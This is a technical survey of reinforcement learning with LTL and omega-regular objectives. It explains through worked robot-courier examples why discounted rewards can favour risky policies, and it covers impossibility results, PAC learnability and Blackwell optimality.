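The bound $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T] \le P_\pi(T<\infty)$ means that discounting never overestimates a policy's chance of success, which makes its errors cautious ones for some purposes. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) presents a method for finding the starting states from which a robot with deterministic dynamics can reach a target without first hitting an obstacle. The paper also interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues, but its method discounts the robot's margins from the target and the obstacles instead of a reward for arrival. For every $\gamma$, the set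 of certified states lies inside the true set, and under mild technical conditions it approaches the true set as $\gamma$ tends to 1. A robot that attempts the task only from certified states may therefore decline a task it could have completed, but it never attempts an impossible one.

When an agent compares policies in an uncertain world, the underestimate is no longer cautious, because it is larger for slow policies than for fast ones. At $\gamma = 0.9$, discounting reduces the value of the safe 20-step road from its true success probability of 1 to 0.12, but reduces the value of a risky 5-step road only from 0.5 to 0.30, so the agent prefers the risky road. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, both values approach the true probabilities and the agent prefers the safe road again.

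The return happens before $\gamma$ reaches 1. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic positional policies, so those with success probability below $R$ have a highest success probability, $R' < R$. Their discounted values are all at most $R'$. Once $V_\gamma$ exceeds $R'$, none of them can be optimal, so any deterministic positional policy that maximises the discounted reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the MDP. In the example with two roads, the agent switches to the safe one at about $\gamma = 0.993$ if $p = 0.9$, and at about $\gamma = 0.99993$ if $p = 0.999$.

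## Goals that must recur: when reward counts visits

A courier robot with a regular round must visit the customer's door infinitely often. In LTL this goal is $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$, where $d$ means that the robot is at the door, and its one-state automaton takes an accepting transition whenever $d$ holds. The simplest translation gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition and 0 for every other transition. A robot that stops visiting the door then stops receiving reward, but the reward also grows with the number of visits. The objective requires only that there is no last visit, so a robot that visits every minute and one that visits every month satisfy it equally well.

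Hahn and colleagues illustrate the difference with two policies. The first always produces an accepting transition every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second produces one at every step; otherwise, it never produces any. The first policy is better because it satisfies the objective with probability 1 instead of 0.5. Yet with a reward of 1 per accepting transition, its expected long-run average reward is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the second. With discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected returns are about 10.5 and 50, if the first possible reward comes on the first step under both policies.

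### Probability multiplied by frequency

Under a positional policy in a finite product MDP, every run eventually settles, with probability 1, in some set of states that it then keeps revisiting for ever. Let $P(C)$ be the probability that the run settles in the set $C$, and let $f_C$ be the long-run fraction of steps in $C$ that are accepting transitions. Then

$$\text{average reward} = \sum_C P(C)\,f_C, \qquad \text{satisfaction probability} = \sum_{C:\,f_C>0} P(C).$$

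The reward weights each outcome by its frequency of accepting transitions, but any positive frequency satisfies the objective equally well. A policy can therefore make up for a low probability of success with a high frequency of accepting transitions when it succeeds.

For the one-time goal $\mathsf{F}d$, the two sums are equal. Every transition after a delivery is accepting, so $f_C$ is 1 if the package has arrived and 0 if it hasn't. The average reward therefore equals the probability of delivery. With discounting, the same reward sums to $\gamma^{T+1}/(1-\gamma)$ for an arrival after $T$ steps, which leads to the same choices as a single reward on arrival.

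For $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$, the frequency of visits can take many values between 0 and 1. A robot with enough memory can visit the door at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It then satisfies the objective but earns an average reward of 0, the same as a robot that never visits.

In an environment without randomness, average reward still leads to the right choice. If any policy satisfies the objective, the best average is positive, and a policy can reach it only by visiting the door infinitely often. Discounted reward can fail even there, because visits that eventually stop also add to it. Hahn and colleagues use a benchmark called *deferred*, in which the agent chooses between two chains of states at the start. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but none after it ends, while the second has none until it ends, after which they continue forever. If each chain takes 20 steps,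 the first is worth $(1-\gamma^{20})/(1-\gamma)$ and the second $\gamma^{20}/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ these values are 8.8 and 1.2, so the agent chooses the first chain and violates the objective. At $\gamma = 0.99$ they are 18.2 and 81.8, so it chooses correctly. The preference changes at about $\gamma = 0.966$, where $\gamma^{20} = 1/2$.

This mistake disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, as the mistakes with a single delivery do. The mistake about frequency remains, because it is already present in the average reward. For a fixed positional policy in a finite MDP, $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted return tends to the average reward as $\gamma \to 1$. Raising $\gamma$ therefore brings the agent closer to maximising the product of probability and frequency.

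### The riskReward benchmark

Hahn and colleagues turned this conflict into a small benchmark, later named *riskReward*. The environment has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and the robot starts in Cell 0. Cells 2 and 3 are labeled $g$, and Cell 1 is labeled $b$. The objective is $\mathsf{G}\neg b \wedge \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}g$, so the robot must never enter Cell 1 and must be in Cell 2 or 3 infinitely often.

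The robot has two sensible options in Cell 0. It can keep moving between Cell 0 and Cell 3, which guarantees an accepting transition on every other step. Or it can gamble, reaching Cell 2 with probability $p$ and Cell 1 with probability $1-p$. In Cell 2 it can stay and take an accepting transition at every step. If it lands in Cell 1, it has violated the objective and gets no further reward.

In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues set $p$ to 0.9 and describe the risky policy as leading to an accepting transition at every step with probability 0.9. This must mean a single gamble at the start, because with a fresh 90% chance at each step, the robot would take accepting transitions infinitely often with probability 1, and both policies would satisfy the objective.

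Both policies can collect their first reward on the second step. Counting time from that step, which removes a common factor $\gamma$, their discounted values are

$$V_{\text{risky}} = \frac{0.9}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = 1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted return is 90 for the risky policy and 50.3 for the safe one. The long-run averages are 0.9 and 0.5. The agent chooses the risky policy under both measures, although the safe policy satisfies the objective with certainty and the risky one fails on one run in ten.

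The agent would accept much worse odds than these. It gambles whenever $p > 1/(1+\gamma)$, and this threshold falls towards 1/2 as $\gamma$ rises. If the safe policy had an accepting transition only on every $n$th step, starting with the first one counted, the condition would be

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^n} = \frac{1}{1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}},$$

and the threshold would fall towards $1/n$. The table gives the failure probability that the agent accepts, next to the figures for the courier who could save 15 steps on a single delivery.

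| $\gamma$ | One delivery, 15 steps saved | Reward at every step instead of every 2nd | Reward at every step instead of every 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 79.4% | 47.4% | 84.6% |
| 0.99 | 14.0% | 49.7% | 89.5% |
| 0.999 | 1.5% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| limit as $\gamma \to 1$ | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The loss from a single delay vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but when a goal must recur, visiting it less often reduces the total reward by a fixed share, however patient the agent is. Raising $\gamma$ gives more weight to the many later visits, which makes the agent slightly more willing to gamble.

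A $\gamma$ below 1/9 produces the right choice in *riskReward*, because the first reward then counts for so much that a certain first visit outweighs everything later. But this depends on the layout. If the first visit came two steps later under the safe policy than under the risky one, the safe policy would be worth 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and the risky one 1. The agent would again face the trade-off between speed and risk that a single delivery creates.

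As with a single delivery, the penalty needed to correct the choice depends on the odds. If the robot loses $R$ on every step after it lands in Cell 1, the average reward of the gamble becomes $p-(1-p)R$. The robot chooses the safe policy if $R$ is above 4 for $p = 0.9$, and above 49 for $p = 0.99$.

### Rewards from Rabin automata

Penalties were part of the first attempt to translate omega-regular objectives for model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns what to do without estimating the transition probabilities. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published this translation in 2014, and Hahn and colleagues describe it and show where it fails.

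The method uses deterministic Rabin automata, which can check every omega-regular objective without guessing. Instead of one set of accepting transitions, a Rabin automaton has a list of pairs $(B_0,G_0), (B_1,G_1), \ldots$ of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in $G_i$ infinitely often and transitions in $B_i$ only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues gave each pair its own reward function on the product MDP:

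$$\rho_i(e) = \begin{cases} -R_- & \text{if } e \in B_i,\\ R_+ & \text{if } e \in G_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_-$ and $R_+$ are positive. A large $R_-$ should make it unprofitable to keep taking transitions in $B_i$.

Their claim, as Hahn and colleagues report it, was that if some policy satisfies an objective with probability 1, then there are a pair $i$, a discount factor $\gamma_*$ and a ratio $R_*$ such that, whenever $\gamma \ge \gamma_*$ and $R_-/R_+ \ge R_*$, every policy that maximises the discounted reward $\rho_i$ also satisfies the objective with probability 1. The designer could then try the pairs one after another with a severe enough penalty.

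*riskReward* is a counterexample to this. A deterministic Büchi automaton is a Rabin automaton with a single pair whose set $B$ is empty, so the penalty never applies and the ratio makes no difference. When $p > 1/2$, the agent therefore gambles at every $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

The other counterexample involves two pairs and does not depend on visit frequency. The robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. In each cell it can rest, which keeps it there, or go, which moves it to the other cell in its row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in its column with probability $1-p$. The start's row neighbour is labelled $g_0$, its column neighbour $g_1$, and the opposite corner $b$. The objective is to settle permanently in either neighbouring cell and never enter the opposite corner.

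This is easy to satisfy with probability 1. The robot goes once and then rests wherever it lands. But each pair of the Rabin automaton covers only one of the two acceptable cells:

| Where the robot ends up for good | Objective satisfied? | Reward per step, pair 0 | Reward per step, pair 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | $-R_-$ | $-R_-$ |
| Row neighbour ($g_0$) | yes | $R_+$ | $-R_-$ |
| Column neighbour ($g_1$) | yes | $-R_-$ | $R_+$ |
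| Trap, after entering the opposite corner | no | $0$ | $0$ |

Suppose the designer chooses pair 0 and the robot's first move takes it to the column neighbour. Resting there would satisfy the objective, but it costs $R_-$ at every step for ever. Going again leads back to the start with probability $1-p$, from where the robot can try again for the row neighbour, and into the opposite corner with probability $p$. Even the trap is better paid than resting, so the agent goes. Let $v$ be the probability that it eventually reaches the row neighbour in this way. Then

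$$v = p + (1-p)^2\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

With pair 1, the same calculation gives $1/(1+p)$. At $p = 1/2$, both probabilities are 2/3, so the agent ends up in the trap on one run in three, although it could have succeeded every time. At $p = 0.9$, the probabilities are 90.9% for pair 0 and 52.6% for pair 1. Neither pair gives a probability of 1 for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

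A higher penalty doesn't help here. With $p = 1/2$, $R_+ = 1$ and $R_- = 10$, the policy that satisfies the objective has an average reward of $0.5 - 5 = -4.5$ under pair 0, while the policy that keeps gambling averages 0.67. Raising $R_-$ widens the gap, because the penalty applies in a cell where the robot ought to stay. Applying $R_-$ in the trap as well wouldn't change the agent's choice, because resting in the column neighbour and falling into the trap would then bring the same penalty per step, and going would still offer a chance of reaching the row neighbour.

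Hahn and colleagues conclude that one can't choose a Rabin pair in advance. The documentation for *Mungojerrie*, a University of Colorado Boulder tool for testing rewards for omega-regular objectives, still lists the 2014 method among those the tool implements, with a note that this method may produce incorrect results.

Büchi automata with limited guessing that are good for MDPs have only one set of accepting transitions and no transitions to avoid. This removes the problem of choosing a pair, but not the problem of frequency. Hasanbeig and colleagues adopted such automata in 2018 and 2019, and Hahn and colleagues object that this approach may still produce incorrect results for the reason *riskReward* demonstrates. In their 2020 paper, however, Hahn and colleagues grant that a constant discount factor usually works well in practice. That is plausible where the most reliable policy also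 has the most frequent accepting transitions, or where all the places where the robot can settle have similar frequencies, but a designer usually can't check either condition before training.

### A correct policy from unfinished learning

In their 2020 paper, Hahn and colleagues also tested the reward of 1 per accepting transition, which they call the simple reward, alongside faithful rewards that discount only at accepting transitions or end the run there at random. They knew that the simple reward was not faithful and wanted to see how useful it was in practice. They trained agents by Q-learning, nearly always with a discount factor of 0.99999, and varied other settings, such as the learning rate and the number and length of training episodes. The whole search took 207,900 training runs and more than 100 days of processor time.

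To choose settings without using knowledge of the environment, they used the agent's own estimate of the initial state's value. They kept the settings for which this estimate, averaged over three runs, was within 5% of the highest value they had estimated to be achievable, and reported the fastest. They then examined the resulting policies with a model checker, which computes the satisfaction probability exactly from the full MDP.

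On *riskReward*, the simple reward passed. With the selected settings, Q-learning took 0.97 seconds and produced the safe policy, which satisfies the objective with probability 1. But at $\gamma = 0.99999$, the safe policy has a value of about 50,000 and the gamble about 90,000. The agent had therefore failed to find the policy that maximises its reward, and Hahn and colleagues infer that Q-learning had not converged. Their selection rule couldn't detect this because it relied on the same inaccurate estimates. With accurate estimates, the rule would have rejected the safe policy, because its value is 44% below the maximum.

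They suggest that the simple reward needs more training than the others because its values are so large at this discount factor. A rough calculation supports this. Q-learning stores an estimate $Q$ for each action in each state, and after each step it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate for the next state. For staying in Cell 2, where every step pays 1, this gives

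$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,\bigl[\,1-(1-\gamma)\,Q\,\bigr],$$

as long as staying has the highest estimate there. The correct value is 100,000, but each update adds at most $\alpha$. From an initial estimate of 0 and with $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate needs about 693,000 updates to get halfway. *Mungojerrie*'s default training run, with 20,000 episodes of 30 steps, has only 600,000 steps in total. Even if the agent spent all of them in Cell 2, the estimate would reach only about 45,000.

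While the value estimates are still rising, they depend on how often the agent has tried each action as well as on what the action is worth, so the safe policy can look better by chance. With enough further training under Q-learning's usual convergence conditions, the agent would switch to the gamble. A designer who checked only the first policy could judge that policy accurately but would be badly misled about which policy the reward favors.

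## Why no fixed discounted reward works in every environment

For a single delivery in any one finite MDP, some $\gamma$ below 1 makes the courier choose the most reliable road. But a faithful translation needs one reward and one $\gamma$ that work for all transition probabilities. No such pair exists, even if the designer knows every state, action and label.

### A sure road with slow progress

Suppose that one road to the customer leads over an icy slope. At each step the robot gets over it and reaches the door with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise its wheels spin and it stays where it is. It can't fall, so for any $\varepsilon > 0$ it arrives eventually with probability 1. The discounted value of this road is

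$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\gamma^t = \frac{\varepsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the route that is certain to deliver is worth 0.090. The other route is a rotten plank across the ravine, which takes the robot to the door in one step with probability 0.1 and otherwise drops it. The plank is worth $0.1 \times 0.99 = 0.099$, so the robot prefers a 10% chance of delivery to certain delivery.

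The random deadline arrives with probability 0.01 at each step, while the robot crosses with probability 0.001. The deadline is ten times as likely to come first, so the robot crosses in time in only about one run in eleven.

A higher $\gamma$ corrects the choice, but a slower slope brings the mistake back:

| $\gamma$ | Slope, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Slope, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | Slope, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | Plank | Agent takes the plank if $\varepsilon$ is below |
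|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.00111 |
| 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.000111 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.0000111 |

If the plank holds with probability $p$, the threshold in the last column is $p(1-\gamma)/(1-p\gamma)$. This is positive for every $\gamma < 1$, so for any such $\gamma$, some slope is slow enough to fall below it.

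As $\varepsilon$ tends to 0 with $\gamma$ fixed, the value of the slope tends smoothly to 0. But the satisfaction probability is 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$ and drops to 0 only at $\varepsilon = 0$, where the robot never gets across.

### The impossibility theorem

Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine avoids this mistake in every environment, even one that rewards the robot for waiting at the slope. They give a fixed set of states, actions and labels such that, for every reward machine and every $\gamma$, some transition probabilities make a reward-maximising policy suboptimal for "eventually reach the goal".

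The counterexample has four states: a start, a goal, a waiting state and a dead end. Action $a_1$ leads from the start to the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise to the dead end. Action $a_2$ leads from the start to the waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. In the paper, $a_2$ has its own probability, which the proof sets to 1. This is the choice between the plank and the slope, with one extra step before the slope.

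Suppose that some reward machine with discount factor $\gamma$ is faithful for all $p$ and $\varepsilon$, with its rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A contradiction follows in four steps.

1. Set $p = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. Now $a_1$ always reaches the goal and $a_2$ never does, so the run through $a_1$ must earn more than the run that waits forever, by some margin $\eta > 0$.
2. Choose $t$ so large that $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma) \le \eta/2$. Rewards after the first $t$ steps can add at most $\eta/2$, so a run that waits for $t$ steps earns at least $\eta/2$ less than the run through $a_1$, whatever happens later.
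3. Make $\varepsilon$ positive, but so small that the agent leaves the waiting state within $t$ steps with probability at most $(1-\gamma)\eta/8$. No run earns more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so these early departures raise the expected return of $a_2$ by at most $\eta/8$.
4. Lower $p$ slightly below 1, so that the expected return of $a_1$ falls by at most $\eta/4$. It still exceeds that of $a_2$ by at least $\eta/8$.

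The reward therefore favours $a_1$, which reaches the goal with probability $p < 1$, over $a_2$, which reaches it with probability 1.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on the step when it first arrives, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The margin is then $\eta = 1$, and the proof uses $t = 528$, $p = 0.75$ and $\varepsilon$ of about 2.4 in a million. These numbers are extreme because the proof must hold for every possible reward machine. For this particular reward with $p = 0.75$, the agent already makes the wrong choice whenever $\varepsilon$ is below about 3%.

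The proof doesn't rely on the reward machine having finite memory, so it also covers bounded rewards that depend on the entire history. Alur and colleagues add that a similar proof works for safety objectives, where the agent's mistake can be to delay instead of to rush. Suppose the robot stands on a crumbling ledge and must never fall into the ravine. If it stays, it falls with probability 0.001 at each step, so it eventually falls with probability 1. If it climbs, it reaches firm ground for good with probability 0.1 and otherwise falls at once. Climbing is the only right choice. But with a reward of 1 for each step that begins outside the ravine and $\gamma = 0.99$, staying is worth 91.0 and climbing 10.9, so the agent stays.

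### Changing the environment as well as the reward

The designer could also change the environment in which the agent trains, for example by adding states or ending runs at random. Alur and colleagues study reductions of this kind that a programmer can simulate without knowing $P$. The simulation uses the original environment as a black box and takes at most one step in it for each step in the new one. It must also be possible to convert a policy for the new environment into a policy for the original.

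A learner rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so a useful reduction should also be robust, meaning that a policy close enough to optimal in the new environment should be as close to optimal as required in the original. Alur and colleagues prove that no robust reduction exists from safety objectives to discounted reward, because tiny errors in the transition probabilities can change which policy satisfies a safety objective. In their example, one action keeps the agent safe forever and another always leads to a violation. If both probabilities fall from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$, repeating the first action forever leads to a violation with probability 1, while the second action has some chance of avoiding a violation. The optimal policy for the altered environment therefore satisfies the objective with probability 0 in the original.

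Discounted reward is less sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's simulation lemma implies that a policy that is optimal for slightly wrong probabilities is nearly optimal for the true ones. A reduction without access to $P$ must treat both environments in the example alike, and because they differ by $\varepsilon$, the new environments it produces differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, a policy that is optimal in the new environment built from the altered original is therefore nearly optimal in the one built from the unaltered original. A robust reduction would convert this policy into one that is optimal in the altered original and nearly optimal in the unaltered one, but no such policy exists.

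Alur and colleagues left open whether a reduction to some kind of reward could preserve exactly optimal policies without being robust. For discounted reward and finitely many states, continuity rules out such a reduction too. At $\varepsilon = 0$ in the four-state example, every optimal policy in the new environment must convert into one that chooses $a_1$. The new environment has only finitely many deterministic positional policies, and their discounted values vary continuously with $\varepsilon$. So for small enough $\varepsilon > 0$, the best of them was already optimal at $\varepsilon = 0$ and still converts into a policy that chooses $a_1$, which is now the wrong action. A reduction to discounted reward therefore needs a parameter that the designer adjusts to the environment.

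### How much a finite beginning determines

Both impossibility results rely on the fact that a long enough initial part of any single run nearly determines its discounted return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two runs share their first $n$ steps, their discounted returns differ by at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 917 steps determine the return to within 0.01. At $\gamma = 0.999$, this takes 11,508 steps.

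*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) turns this property into a definition. The paper extends safety and liveness from yes-or-no requirements to functions that give every infinite sequence a value. It calls such a function "discounting" if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a length $n$ such that any two sequences with the same first $n$ entries have values within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The paper notes that this is uniform continuity and that discounted sums have it.

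They also connect discounting to safety. A function is safe if a finite prefix of the sequence is enough to refute any false claim that "the value is at least $v$", and co-safe if the same holds for false claims that "the value is at most $v$". They prove that a real-valued function is discounting exactly when it is both safe and co-safe. Alpern and Schneider's decomposition carries over, so every function is the minimum of a safe function and a live one. For discounted sums this decomposition is trivial because the sum is already safe, so by this classification a discounted return has no liveness part.

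The original objectives, written as functions with value 1 for satisfaction and 0 for violation, fail at least one half of the test:

| Objective | Can a finite beginning prove a violation? | Can a finite beginning prove satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{F}d$, arrive eventually | no | yes |
| $\mathsf{G}\neg h$, never enter the ravine | yes | no |
| $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$, visit infinitely often | no | no |
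| Arrive within $k$ steps | yes | yes |

Of these goals, a discounted return can exactly match only arrival within $k$ steps. A reward machine can count the steps and give a reward of $\gamma^{-T}$ for an arrival after $T \le k$ steps. This cancels the discount, so every arrival by the deadline has a return of 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest reward is 2.7 for a deadline of 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. If the goal is to arrive eventually, with no deadline, the rewards would have to grow without limit and the machine would need unlimited memory.

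The same bound explains why small probabilities barely affect discounted reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 917 steps determine the discounted reward to within 0.01, and an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step happens within those steps in fewer than one run in a thousand. Over an infinite run, the event happens with probability 1, so $\mathsf{F}d$ holds with probability 1.

### Learning from a bounded number of samples

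An agent that learns the satisfaction probability directly, without discounting, faces a related limit. A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any accuracy $\eta$ and failure probability $\delta$, it finds a policy within $\eta$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$, using a number of samples bounded in advance. In the usual efficient version, the bound is polynomial in $1/\eta$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. PAC algorithms of this kind exist for discounted reward. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL objective has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps always determine whether the objective is satisfied.

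Their argument uses two environments that differ only in which of two actions is the right one. In both, the agent starts in a state $g$ and wants to reach $h$. One action leads to $h$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and the other leads to a trap with probability $\varepsilon$; otherwise the agent stays in $g$. The right action reaches $h$ with probability 1 if the agent keeps choosing it. But until the agent has left $g$ at least once, the two environments look identical and it can only guess. For a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of samples $N$ must satisfy

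$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, this is 1,609 samples for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and about 1.6 million for $\varepsilon = 0.000001$. No bound holds for every $\varepsilon$, even if the agent can sample any state and action without having to travel there.

A discounted learner avoids the problem because its choice of action barely changes the discounted value. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, the right action has a value of about 0.0001 and the wrong one 0. Any policy is within 0.01 of the optimum, so the learner can meet that accuracy without taking any samples.

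To cover all other non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues show that each has a run with a loop that the agent can repeat any number of times and still leave in a way that changes whether the run satisfies the formula. For $\mathsf{F}d$, the agent loops by waiting at the depot and exits by making a late delivery. For $\mathsf{G}\neg h$, it loops by driving safely and exits by falling late. They label the two environments so that staying in $g$ follows the loop and only one of the two exits satisfies the formula. Learning the formula in these environments is as hard as learning to reach $h$. For finitary formulas, they reduce the task to collecting rewards over a fixed number of steps, which has a known PAC algorithm.

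They also ran several published algorithms on these two environments with $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.001, counting a policy as successful if it came within 0.1 of the optimum. For each $\varepsilon$, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but the rise took more samples when $\varepsilon$ was smaller. A user who doesn't know $\varepsilon$ therefore can't tell from these results how many samples are enough.

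At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved the impossibility for safety objectives, and they report that their proof also adapts to reachability. They consider an algorithm that supposedly outputs at most $N$ poor policies, and two environments that differ in which actions eventually cause a violation, so that no policy is nearly optimal in both. But if violations are rare enough, the first $2N+1$ samples will most likely show none in either environment, so the algorithm can't produce mostly good policies for both.

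### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

The lower bound grows without limit only because $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. If the agent knows that every non-zero transition probability is at least some positive $p_{\min}$, it can rule out unseen transitions with high confidence after enough attempts. With $p_{\min} = 0.001$, a possible outcome has less than a 0.001 chance of not appearing in 6,905 attempts. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues used this assumption for a PAC algorithm in 2014. That year, Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu instead assumed that the agent knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Their guarantee, as Yang and colleagues describe it, also depends on the time the MDP needs to reach a steady state.

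Another option is to use a bound on how long runs take to settle, as in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023). A run may reach a set of states that it can never leave and whose states it can always revisit. For a fixed policy, the recurrence time is the smallest number of steps in which a run visits every state of some such set twice with probability at least $1-\eta$. The recurrence time of an MDP is the largest such time over all positional policies. The algorithm treats every insufficiently tried action as leading to certain success, which makes the agent explore it. It stops once it has sufficiently tried every action that its current policy can reach within the recurrence time. With high probability, the resulting policy is within $6\eta$ of the optimum. The number of samples is polynomial in the recurrence time and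 the other parameters.

Knowing $p_{\min}$ is enough to bound the recurrence time $T$ in an MDP with $|S|$ states, though often very loosely:

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\eta/2)}{\log\bigl(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\bigr)}.$$

The courier's original MDP has 13 states and a smallest probability of 0.1. For $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives about 780 trillion steps, although the robot settles at the door or in the ravine within about a dozen steps. A designer who knows the length of the roads can give the algorithm a far more useful number than a designer who knows only the smallest probability.

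In 2024, Jakub Svoboda and colleagues used a third quantity, the expected distance to the goal in runs that reach it, to obtain a PAC guarantee for reachability goals. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses the same quantity for turn-based games.

Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still converge in the limit. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) credit Le and colleagues (2024) with the first method that does so for all LTL objectives. It solves a sequence of discounted problems with $\gamma$ approaching 1 rather than relying on one fixed discount factor.

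Their own method works with the goal directly and uses a guessed lower bound on $p_{\min}$. Stage $k$ uses the guess $1/2^k$ and takes enough samples that, if the guess is correct, it finds a policy within $1/2^k$ of the optimum with failure probability at most $1/2^k$. Eventually $1/2^k$ is smaller than both the true $p_{\min}$ and the gap between the optimum and the next-best deterministic positional policy. From then on, every successful stage finds an optimal policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

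In the example with the slope and the plank, the agent's guesses become small enough at stage 10 if the robot crosses the slope with probability one in a thousand per step, and at stage 20 if the probability is one in a million. In the first case, the chance that stage 10 or any later stage fails is at most 1 in 512. Palasamudram and colleagues report that optimal policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks. But the stage at which the guesses become small enough depends on the unknown probabilities, so an agent that has already found the best road cannot tell that it has reached that stage.

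## What the choice of discount factor rules out

No single $\gamma$ suits every environment, so a designer must choose one for each. That choice limits how far away a payoff can be and still influence the agent. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, a reward's weight falls to about 37% after $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is called the effective horizon, and to less than 1% after five times as many. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps. If a reward of 1 arrives on every step forever, the first 500 steps account for 99.3% of the discounted total.

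A low discount factor can make an agent reject the only plan that satisfies a liveness goal, although a distant payoff can still count if it is large enough. Suppose a robot courier's regular round depends on a bridge that will collapse permanently after 1,000 steps unless the robot spends its first 100 steps reinforcing it. Let $v$ be the discounted value of a round that yields steady reward forever. Reinforcing the bridge is worth $\gamma^{100}v$, and ignoring it is worth $(1-\gamma^{1000})v$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ these are $0.366v$ and $0.99996v$, so the robot ignores the bridge and later violates $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$, the goal of making deliveries infinitely often, with certainty. It prefers the repair only when $\gamma$ is above about $0.9982$.

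### Steps and seconds

The discount applies per step, and a step has no fixed duration. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon of 100 steps lasts 10 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and 100 minutes for one that acts once a minute. An engineer who shortens the simulator's time step to make the physics more accurate therefore makes the agent discount each second of delay more heavily, unless the engineer also raises $\gamma$.

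To keep the urgency constant when the step length changes from $h$ to $h'$, the new discount factor must be

$$\gamma' = \gamma^{\,h'/h}.$$

The weight of a reward then halves after the same number of seconds as before. The table starts from $\gamma = 0.99$ at one step per second, where the weight halves every 69 seconds. Its third column gives the failure probability that a courier accepts to deliver one minute earlier.

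| Step length | Effective horizon at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Failure accepted to save a minute at $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma$ that keeps the urgency constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 99.8% | 0.9990 |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 45.3% | 0.99 |
| 1 minute | 100 minutes | 1.0% | 0.547 |

With the values in the last column, the accepted failure probability is 45.3% in every row.

Rewards that accrue over time also need adjusting. If steps become ten times shorter, a reward per step must shrink to about a tenth, or it will grow relative to one-off rewards such as the one for a delivery. If an action such as "drive to the next junction" can take a second or an hour, a fixed discount per action makes the total discount depend on the number of junctions instead of the time taken. To discount by time, the discount for each action has to be $\gamma$ raised to the power of its duration.

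### Blackwell optimality

A designer who doesn't want the horizon to affect the agent's choices could raise $\gamma$ until further increases no longer change those choices. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for all discount factors above some threshold below 1.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. The discounted value of a deterministic positional policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so the values of two such policies either agree for every $\gamma$ or cross only finitely many times. A finite MDP has finitely many of these policies and finitely many starting states, so there is a last crossing below 1, and above it the ranking of the policies never changes.

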